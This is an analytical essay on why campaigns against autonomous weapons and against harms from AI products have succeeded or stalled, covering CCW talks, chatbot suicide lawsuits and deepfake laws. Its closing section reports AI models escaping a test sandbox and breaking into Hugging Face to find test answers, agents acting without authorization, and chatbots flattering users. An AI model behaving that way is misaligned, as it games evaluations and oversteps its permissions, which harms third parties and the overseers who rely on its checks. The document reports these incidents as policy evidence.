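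Lebanon doesn't fit this pattern. It joined the mine treaty in the past year while there was still conflict on its territory, and Norwegian People's Aid praised its courage. The Lebanese had lived with mines and unexploded munitions from earlier wars for decades, and that may have mattered more to them than the current fighting. Lebanon's army may also have had no plans to use mines to defend a border, in which case the country gave up little by joining. Its accession at least shows that states under attack don't always turn against the ban.

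In Ukraine, the balance between the mines' military value and their harm to civilians could change once the fighting stops. Refugees will return to fields that both armies have mined. If Ukraine follows the pattern in Syria, civilian casualties will rise for a time, when the mines no longer serve to slow an enemy advance. Article 20 prevents a withdrawal from the treaty from taking effect during an armed conflict, so the end of the war will also free Ukraine to leave lawfully, around the time its farmers begin to find the mines.

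## How has the campaign against autonomous weapons fared without survivors to speak for it?

In October 2012, organizations that had won the bans on mines and cluster munitions began a campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A few already exist, such as Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into the radar. But the campaigners had no survivors of such weapons to bring to a conference, so their progress shows how well the earlier campaigns' methods work without survivors.

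### What the campaign copied

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013, with a life-size talking robot outside the Houses of Parliament. Conor Fortune's *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* describes a Nobel Peace Prize winner and a robotics professor standing beside it. The organizers hoped to reuse what had worked against mines and cluster munitions. Victims had belonged to both of those coalitions, but the new campaign had no survivors and presented a robot to photographers instead.

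The campaign against autonomous weapons, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, included several NGOs that had been central to the bans on mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers (Human Rights Watch, 2013). In *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London* (2013), the British disarmament group Article 36 says it was the first NGO to call for a ban on these weapons.

In its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty with a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on developing, producing and using these weapons. Campaigners took their main argument from the mine campaign. They said a machine could not tell civilians from soldiers, so using one would violate the principle of distinction. Governments took the subject to the CCW in 2014, the forum where talks on mines and cluster munitions had failed.

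American policy gave the campaigners some early hope. In 1995 a change in Pentagon policy had opened the way to the ban on blinding lasers. A 2012 Pentagon directive then generally allowed, for up to ten years, only autonomous systems that used nonlethal force, and Human Rights Watch called this in effect the world's first moratorium. But senior officials could waive the directive, and the United States has since resisted binding rules.

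### Why the old methods fit badly

In 2020 the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against mines and blinding lasers. Rosert had studied why napalm got a protocol in 1980 and cluster munitions did not. Sauer belongs to a committee of scientists that has pressed for limits on military robots since 2009. Both wanted the campaign to succeed but thought it was copying the earlier ones too closely.

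They sorted a campaign's strategy into three components. The first is how it presents the issue. Its message should be simple, concrete and emotional, and tied to a rule people already accept. The second is how it works with other actors, by winning over leading organizations, lobbying governments and shaming the reluctant ones. The third is its choice of institution, which can mean using an existing forum, reforming it or leaving it.

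| | Mines | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Mines maim civilians | Blinding is cruel | "Killer robots" |
| Images and casualty data | Many | None, but a familiar injury | None |
| Characteristic injury | Lost limbs | Blindness | None |
| Rule to build on | Distinction | Unnecessary suffering | Human control, not yet law |
| Leading governments | Canada and others | Sweden and France | None |
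| Forum | Left the CCW | CCW | CCW |

The campaign did well in its dealings with other organizations and governments. By 2020 it had 160 member organizations in 66 countries, and most governments credited NGOs with getting the subject onto the UN's agenda. Its problems were in how it presented the issue and where it pursued a treaty.

The phrase "killer robots" was memorable, but it led newspapers to illustrate the story with the Terminator. Opponents could then dismiss the talks as premature, much as governments had dismissed the first proposal to ban blinding lasers as science fiction.

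There was also no clear category of weapon to ban, because autonomy is a function that almost any weapon may soon have. A pilot might steer a drone in the morning and let it choose its own targets in the afternoon. An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell, but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether the pilot or the software picks its targets.

A surgeon cannot tell from a wound whether a person or a program chose the victim, because the explosive does the same damage either way. Coupland and Korver could describe the injury that a buried mine causes, but nobody could write an equivalent paper on autonomous weapons, however many people those weapons hurt.

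The comparison is limited because it covers only three campaigns, and the two completed ones both succeeded. Rosert and her colleague acknowledged that they could not say which components mattered most or which combination would be enough. They still recommended basing the case on human dignity, asking for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban, and challenging the consensus rule inside the CCW.

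### A film, letters and polls

The 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* gave the campaign fictional victims. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, was the main group behind it, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell advised. In the film, palm-sized drones recognize faces and kill their targets with a small explosive charge to the head. They kill politicians, then students who have shared a video about corruption. One student is on a video call with his mother when the drones arrive.

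The film made an abstract danger easy to picture, as the description of one napalm victim had done for newspaper readers during the Korean War. A great many people watched it, but a government could answer that none of it had happened, which nobody could say about Tun Channareth's injuries.

Scientists supplied the expertise that surgeons and retired generals had brought to the mine campaign. In 2013, 272 experts from 37 countries called for a prohibition. A 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Tens of thousands of people have signed this letter or later ones. Although the signers knew the technology, they were forecasting harm, without the kind of casualty counts that surgeons had given the mine campaign.

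Opinion polls were also encouraging. Rosert and Sauer's *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* cites a 2013 survey in which 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and a 2018 survey in which 71 percent of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. Neither figure measures how much people cared. A voter can dislike the idea of killer robots and never mention it to a politician, and governments probably know this.

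### The argument from human dignity

In 2019, Rosert and Sauer argued for basing the case against autonomous weapons on human dignity. They shared the campaign's doubts about whether machines could recognize civilians, but thought it risky to rely on those doubts. If autonomous weapons are wrong because they can't tell civilians from soldiers, they become acceptable once they can. A government could also propose using them only where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas.

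Although the manufacturers' promise of reliable submunitions turned out to be false, a promise about software might not. AI has improved so much since 2019 that it would be unwise to base a permanent ban on the assumption that such a promise will prove false.

According to the dignity argument, a machine doesn't understand what it means to take a life, so people who let it decide whom to kill reduce the victim to a data point. This wrongs a soldier as much as a civilian. On this view, humans should always make life-and-death decisions in war, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

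Some critics object that nobody agrees on what dignity means. The reply is that the law of war already relies on vague ideas, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. Others say the argument sets morality against law. Rosert and Sauer answer that the two are closely connected, but starting with the moral point avoids a long dispute about which existing rule applies.

A blunter objection is that a dead person is equally dead whoever made the decision. Rosert and Sauer reply that a death nobody decided on is arbitrary, and that a society whose soldiers no longer bear the burden of killing may lose its moral restraint. Their second point seems stronger to me, because armies already kill people without deciding to kill each one. A gunner who shells a tree line doesn't know who is standing in it, and a mine can kill someone who was born after it was laid. Either those deaths also violate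 human dignity, or autonomous weapons are different because their software sorts people before killing them.

The argument is useful to this campaign because it can persuade people who have never met a victim. But it gives them only a principle to defend, with no particular people to help.

### Have recent wars supplied the victims?

Drones now kill and injure people on a large scale. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes US defense secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that they account for most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. The UN reported that drone attacks in Sudan killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children, over a single weekend.

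Deen is too loose in treating these drones as autonomous weapons. Many military drones have a pilot who watches a video feed and chooses the target, and the reports from Sudan do not indicate that software chose the targets there.

The best-known reports of AI in targeting are also inconclusive. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had hunted retreating fighters with drones that could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of these drones had killed anybody on its own. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine said officers still approved the targets, sometimes after about 20 seconds. The army denied using AI to identify militants.

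If the report on Lavender is right, people in Gaza have been victims of AI-assisted targeting, though not clearly of an autonomous weapon, because a human approved each attack, however hastily. The campaign has widened its scope accordingly, and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, now speaks of "AI in the targeting cycle".

Even a survivor of a fully autonomous attack would have trouble testifying that it was autonomous. She would know that a drone hit her house, but the evidence of whether a person or a machine selected the house would be in the attacker's records. She would be more like a cancer patient in Basra who blames depleted uranium than like someone who stepped on a mine. Recent wars have given the campaign a sense of urgency and left many people injured by drones, but the campaign doesn't yet have survivors who can show that a machine made the decision.

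### From the General Assembly to Geneva

Most governments say they want rules. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records that the Assembly adopted Resolution 80/57, which is not binding, on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) summarizes the committee's version as asking the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to complete the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations".

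This majority has hardly changed in size. A similar resolution passed in December 2024 with 166 votes in favor, 3 against and 15 abstentions, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the count from October 2026. The campaign has few states left to win over, but those states matter most. Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the 2024 resolution, and Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among those that abstained. Many of these states were investing heavily in military AI. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also abstained, a year before they began leaving the mine treaty.

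A majority has much less power in the CCW. Its review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates negotiated informally all week.

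Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the mandate's wording day by day. Løvold favors a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the successive drafts are specific.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
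| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |

A clear majority had backed the first version of the text, and a dozen states had wanted to finish within one year. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The final text, agreed on 21 November, gives governments two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

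The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, presented this as progress. He said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that the coming talks should work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows under regulation. But the campaign called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

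The campaigners have the stronger argument. CCW states had already held years of expert talks, and the new mandate lets any one state stop the next round from producing a treaty. The new mandate still goes slightly further than the CCW's 2006 mandate on cluster munitions, which provided only for further discussion.

### What became of the three recommendations

The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, has moved toward the dignity argument. It warns of "digital dehumanisation" and says that technology should not reduce people to "a pattern of 1's and 0's". It still makes the older argument too, and van Rooijen responded to the Geneva decision by saying that delay puts "civilians and humanity at risk". Diplomats have changed less, and Thoni still described the task as sorting weapons under the law of war, where dignity has never been a central concept.

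The demand has changed more clearly. In 2013 the campaign wanted a comprehensive ban. It now calls for new international law "to ensure human control in the use of force", though its website still carries a petition for a treaty banning killer robots. The two political scientists were not solely responsible for this change, because the campaign had already included a duty of human control in a 2019 working paper.

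This demand probably made it easier for governments to agree. In early 2020, only 30 supported a ban. By the middle of the 2026 conference, 98 wanted binding rules of some kind, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Part of the growth comes from asking for less, because the second count includes governments that want binding rules short of a ban.

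The dispute over how to define autonomous weapons has also become less of an obstacle, and it is no longer a good reason to refuse to negotiate. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text that defines them, although Løvold calls the expert group's report from that month heavily watered down.

Nobody has managed to change the consensus rule. The convention does not require consensus, so its members could in theory vote. Two-thirds of the 128 members is 86, so the 98 supporters would have had enough votes if they all belong to the CCW. But a conference that could not agree on its agenda was unlikely to agree to abolish the veto, and the new mandate explicitly requires consensus.

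### Why has it taken so long?

The ICBL and the CMC each got a signed treaty just over five years after they started. The campaign against autonomous weapons has been going for 14 years, and governments have not formally begun to negotiate. Counting from the start of each campaign is fairer than comparing only the diplomatic processes. The Ottawa Process took 14 months from Axworthy's challenge to the signing ceremony, while the Geneva mandate allows two years just for drawing up a text, but the ICBL had already been at work for four years when Axworthy spoke.

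The consensus rule is the most direct cause. Early in the week, a majority supported a binding protocol, but they gave up one word after another because they needed Russia and the United States to agree. The same rule had stopped a mine ban in 1996, even though the victims of mines were highly visible.

But the rule doesn't explain why the majority stays in the CCW. Governments have twice negotiated treaties outside it. They could also ask the General Assembly to convene a treaty conference by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2020 no government seemed ready to lead, and Norway and Canada were fairly quiet. Austria, which wrote the drafts of the mine treaty, has since sponsored resolutions in the General Assembly but has not called its own treaty conference.

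The military value of autonomous weapons gives the majority a reason to hesitate. Unlike giving up mines, which protects a country's own farmers, giving up autonomous weapons does not protect its soldiers from Russia's autonomous weapons. A treaty without the main military powers could still stigmatize the weapons, but it would protect its members much less than the mine ban did.

Military value also explains the opposition. Drones are already central to the war in Ukraine, and a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned before the decision that autonomous weapons could soon become widely accessible. A similar warning had helped the campaign against blinding lasers, but armies did not yet depend on such lasers.

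The lack of victims can't be the whole explanation, since the ban on blinding lasers passed in the CCW without any. It probably matters most to whether governments will negotiate outside the CCW. Evidence of duds in Lebanon had made them readier to do so for cluster munitions, and contaminated countries had resisted exceptions to both the landmine and cluster munition bans. No comparable group of countries is clearing up after autonomous weapons.

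All three causes push toward the same outcome, so a single campaign can't show how much each contributed. I think military value produced the opposition, the consensus rule turned that opposition into a veto, and the absence of victims made it easier for everyone else to accept the veto.

Rauf told Deen that a separate process like Oslo's depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the supporters of a treaty are willing to act. Until then, because of the new mandate, any government that proposes a treaty elsewhere will be told that it is sabotaging talks already under way. Borrie warned of this difficulty before the 2006 conference.

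## What have people harmed by AI products won?

Nobody has yet been able to testify that an autonomous weapon chose them as a target, but many people say that ordinary AI products have harmed them or their children. Two groups have had the most success getting laws passed. Parents who blame chatbots for a child's suicide have won safeguards for young users in California and elsewhere. Teenagers whose classmates made fake nude pictures of them helped win a US federal law in 19 months.

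### Megan Garcia and the Raine family

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in Florida in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play celebrities and fictional characters. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes sexualized conversations between him and one of the chatbots. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed some of the company's technology.

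Garcia's lawyers treated the chatbot as a defective product. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at 16. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT had become but did not end them. They also allege that the company already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had rushed out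 a dangerous version of ChatGPT "to try to win the AI race".

On 16 September 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother using the name Jane Doe testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Garcia said Character.AI had designed its chatbots to blur the line between person and machine. Raine said his son started using ChatGPT for homework and ended up confiding in it. Six weeks later, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

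### From testimony to California's chatbot law

California moved faster than Congress. State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced Senate Bill 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued. Garcia appeared with Padilla at a press conference and testified for the bill at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. When the Raines' story became public in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about it. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 and the Senate passed it 33 to 3. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025.

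Padilla's office names both boys in explaining why the law was needed. The Raine case probably helped the bill pass, though it can't have prompted it, since the bill was already before the legislature when Adam died. Leaked internal documents from Meta probably helped too. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* notes that they drew attention to the bill because they reportedly showed Meta's chatbot having "romantic" conversations with children. Despite both titles, California was not quite first, since New York had passed a shorter law on AI companions in its state budget that May.

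The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, many video game characters and simple voice assistants. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them the chatbot is an AI and, by default, remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

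After the signing, Garcia said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. But the law only requires operators to have a protocol, and does not guarantee that the protocol will work. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop the chatbot from telling the minor outright to engage in sexual conduct. These rules might not cover sexualized role-play in text, the kind of conversation Garcia complained about.

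Some child protection groups and parts of the technology industry opposed the final version, according to SiliconANGLE's *California introduces new child safety law aimed at AI chatbots* (2025). Many child advocates preferred a stricter bill by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Both bills passed the legislature in the same week, but Newsom vetoed the stricter one, saying it might amount to a complete ban for minors. The parents' testimony helped a chatbot law pass almost unopposed, but it did not determine how strict the law would be.

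The argument over scope has continued in other states. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to word new safety rules so that some of their main products are exempt. British and German officials similarly tried to exempt their newer cluster munitions from the ban.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI responded to the Raines' suit the same day, with a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. It introduced parental controls a month later, and in August 2026 it released ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter protections.

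Character.AI made the bigger change. On 29 October 2025, the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act, it announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No law in force at the time required this. The families' lawyers doubted that the company could enforce the restriction, and worried about children who had come to depend on a chatbot and would be cut off.

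In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the families' cases. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports five settled cases, including Garcia's.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several. The company had also lost its founders to Google in 2024 and was competing with ChatGPT and Gemini.

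The Character.ai platform looks likely to survive the company's bankruptcy. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, names a buyer that has bid more than $32 million and plans to keep the platform running. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a license and some other assets. The new owner will not receive the accounts of users under 18. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

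### The attorneys general

Garcia's suit also led several states to investigate Character.AI, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In December 2025, 42 attorneys general asked technology companies for stronger safeguards, and in January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June.

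Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its product was safe. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and of building chatbots that flatter users to keep them talking. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

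This approach avoids the hardest part of the families' suits for damages, which is showing that the chatbot helped cause a death. A state suing for deception must show that the company misled the public about its product, and can use the deaths as evidence of danger without proving what caused each one. The same approach had just worked against Meta, which agreed in August to a settlement worth $942 million.

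OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack. It also says that no system can be perfect, and it wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Arizona's is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general suing, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The coalition against OpenAI is smaller and more partisan, though the 42 attorneys general who signed the December letter came from both parties.

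### Did the chatbots cause the deaths?

OpenAI denies that it is responsible for Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that he had been at risk for years before he used ChatGPT. His family says the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Both accounts could be accurate, since a long record of conversations can contain both good and harmful advice.

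The families have unusually detailed evidence of what happened before a death. A parent with a chat log can read the whole exchange, a kind of record that survivors of drone attacks don't have. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon whose son Mathias died at 15, says that two words about human flourishing came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes those conversations persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

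No one can tell from the log what would have happened without the chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others stay alive, but no one knows how many people were in either group.

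California's courts ask whether something was a substantial factor in a death, so the Raines don't have to prove ChatGPT was the only cause. Their case is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco. Some plaintiffs are adults who say ChatGPT damaged their own mental health and can describe the damage themselves. The Garcia case, the first of the chatbot death cases, was settled, so it will never produce a verdict on causation.

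Red Cross surgeons collected many cases of landmine injuries and described a typical one, but nobody has done the same for harm from chatbots. The Berkeley bioethicist Jodi Halpern, who supported California's law, based her case partly on research about social media addiction, arguing that companion chatbots seem to be at least as addictive. That research is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about chatbots.

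The law's own figures won't fill the gap. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number depends on both how much distress users are in and how well the company detects it, so a company that misses most of it will report fewer referrals and appear to have the safer product.

### The teenagers behind the Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photos of her and her friends into fake nudes, then shared them on Snapchat. That month Francesca Mani, also 14, learned that boys at her high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had made such images of girls there. Both girls went public with their mothers' support. Berry's mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator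 from Texas, intervened.

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. Cruz has credited the girls' experience with inspiring it, and the act's contents are consistent with that. Berry's family had struggled to get the pictures taken down, and the act requires online platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. Platforms must also try to find and delete identical copies. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image without consent, or to threaten to, whether it is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor.

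The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. In March, Melania Trump invited Berry and Mani to a discussion at the Capitol, her first major public event on policy since returning to the White House. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Platforms then had a year to set up their removal systems.

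The first lady's support surely helped in a Republican Congress, as did that of Meta, Snap and other companies, for which removing reported images is a modest expense. Nearly every state already punished people who shared real intimate photos without consent, so the sponsors could extend an accepted rule to fake ones, much as the mine campaign had built on the principle of distinction. Digital rights groups objected that people would use the 48-hour rule to get lawful material removed, but they changed few votes.

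There was also no real dispute about what caused the harm. Keck and Sikkink's short causal chain fits a deepfake better than a chatbot death, because the injury is the image itself, with the victim's face in it. Berry didn't need an expert witness to explain how the image had harmed her.

### From images to the tools that make them

The Take It Down Act does not prohibit making a fake nude and keeping it, and it puts no duty on the company whose software made the image. Britain has gone further on both points. A woman who campaigns under the name Jodie discovered in 2021 that a friend had been having such images made of her, and she joined women's groups in calling for a law against creating them. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill in September 2024. The government first resisted parts of it, then added an offense of creating or requesting these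 images to a data bill that Parliament passed in June 2025.

That offense was not yet in force when users of the social network X began, around the turn of the year, asking its chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. Nolan reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk had restricted Grok's image tools after a wave of deepfakes of women and children. Jodie and other campaigners had secured the text of the law, but it was the scandal that led British ministers to bring the new offense into force within weeks.

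In December 2025, before the worst of the Grok affair, the British government had announced that it would also outlaw "nudification" tools. The children's commissioner for England had called for such a ban in April. In the European Union, both the Parliament and the member governments backed amending the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

A ban of this kind is easy to apply to an app that only makes the banned pictures. A company with a general image generator such as Grok must block that one kind of picture, but it can still train a more powerful model the next month, as long as that model blocks the same pictures.

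### What the new rules cover

| | California's SB 243 | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Megan Garcia | Elliston Berry, Francesca Mani and their mothers |
| Main sponsors | Steve Padilla, Josh Becker | Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar |
| From the harm to the signature | About 20 months | 19 months |
| From the first bill to the signature | Under 9 months | 11 months |
| Who has duties | Operators of companion chatbots | People who publish images, platforms that host them |
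| Can victims sue under it? | Yes | No |
| Help for people already harmed | None | Removal of images |
| Limit on how capable a model may be | None | None |

Both laws came much faster than the weapons treaties. A legislature can act alone, and neither group asked anyone to give up a product altogether. Neither law provides for counseling or other care, which the mine survivors had demanded from their governments.

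The rules apply to particular products, users or content. SB 243 regulates one use of a language model and gives children the most protection. The Take It Down Act regulates one kind of image. A company can comply with both without changing how much computing power it uses for training, what its next model can do, or when it releases that model. This doesn't show that lawmakers would have refused to limit those things, because Garcia and Berry didn't ask them to. They wanted to stop what had happened to their families from happening to others, and limiting capability would have been an indirect way to do that. Their requests differ from those of people who warn of catastrophe from future models.

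The lawsuits deal more directly with how companies develop their models. Edelson wants a jury to decide whether OpenAI put speed ahead of safety. The states accuse the company of releasing one model after another with too little testing, and mention that its agents have acted against their users' intentions. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If Iowa wins, a court could order the company to test its agents more carefully, which would affect development more than either law does but would not limit how capable the agents may become.

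## What would a campaign to limit general-purpose AI have to do differently?

Neither Megan Garcia nor Elliston Berry asked lawmakers to limit how capable AI models may become. Other campaigners do. Some want governments to be able to slow development if necessary, some want a pause, and others want a ban on superintelligence, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so none of these campaigners can bring someone who survived it to a conference. They also have to say which models a limit would cover, and a treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly everyone who builds the most capable ones.

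### Letters instead of testimony

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the main group behind *Slaughterbots*, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and strong public support for developing it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

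A month earlier, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures had asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. That deadline is less than four weeks away. Canada was able to back Axworthy's deadline by hosting a signing ceremony, but the people who signed the AI letter can't convene a treaty conference.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, came from inside the industry. Its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers fear that AI will soon do much of the research behind new AI, and that its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. In the letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they ask the US government to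 support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing the whole field.

The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that the signers disagree among themselves. So the letter is good evidence that people in the industry are worried, but weak evidence that they support any particular limit.

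These employees can help a campaign on AI in roughly the way retired generals helped the mine ban. They know the technology, so opponents can't easily claim they misunderstand it. But unlike Norman Schwarzkopf, who had retired when he signed his letter, the AI signers work for companies that are still building the models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

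That is a good reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it is weak evidence about whether the warning is true. Talk of danger can make a product sound powerful, though it also invites regulation. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to keep investors from suing them later, so this admission means less than it would elsewhere.

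Campaigners also cite polls. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that 64 percent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That wording is hard to disagree with, and the figure doesn't show how many of those people would give up a better medicine or a cheaper service to get such a ban.

### Incidents with nobody hurt

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that, in ten test runs, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorized action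 against real systems or people.

Campaigners and some politicians treat these incidents as a sign of worse to come. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such behavior a "warning shot" and urged the leading companies to coordinate on slowing down.

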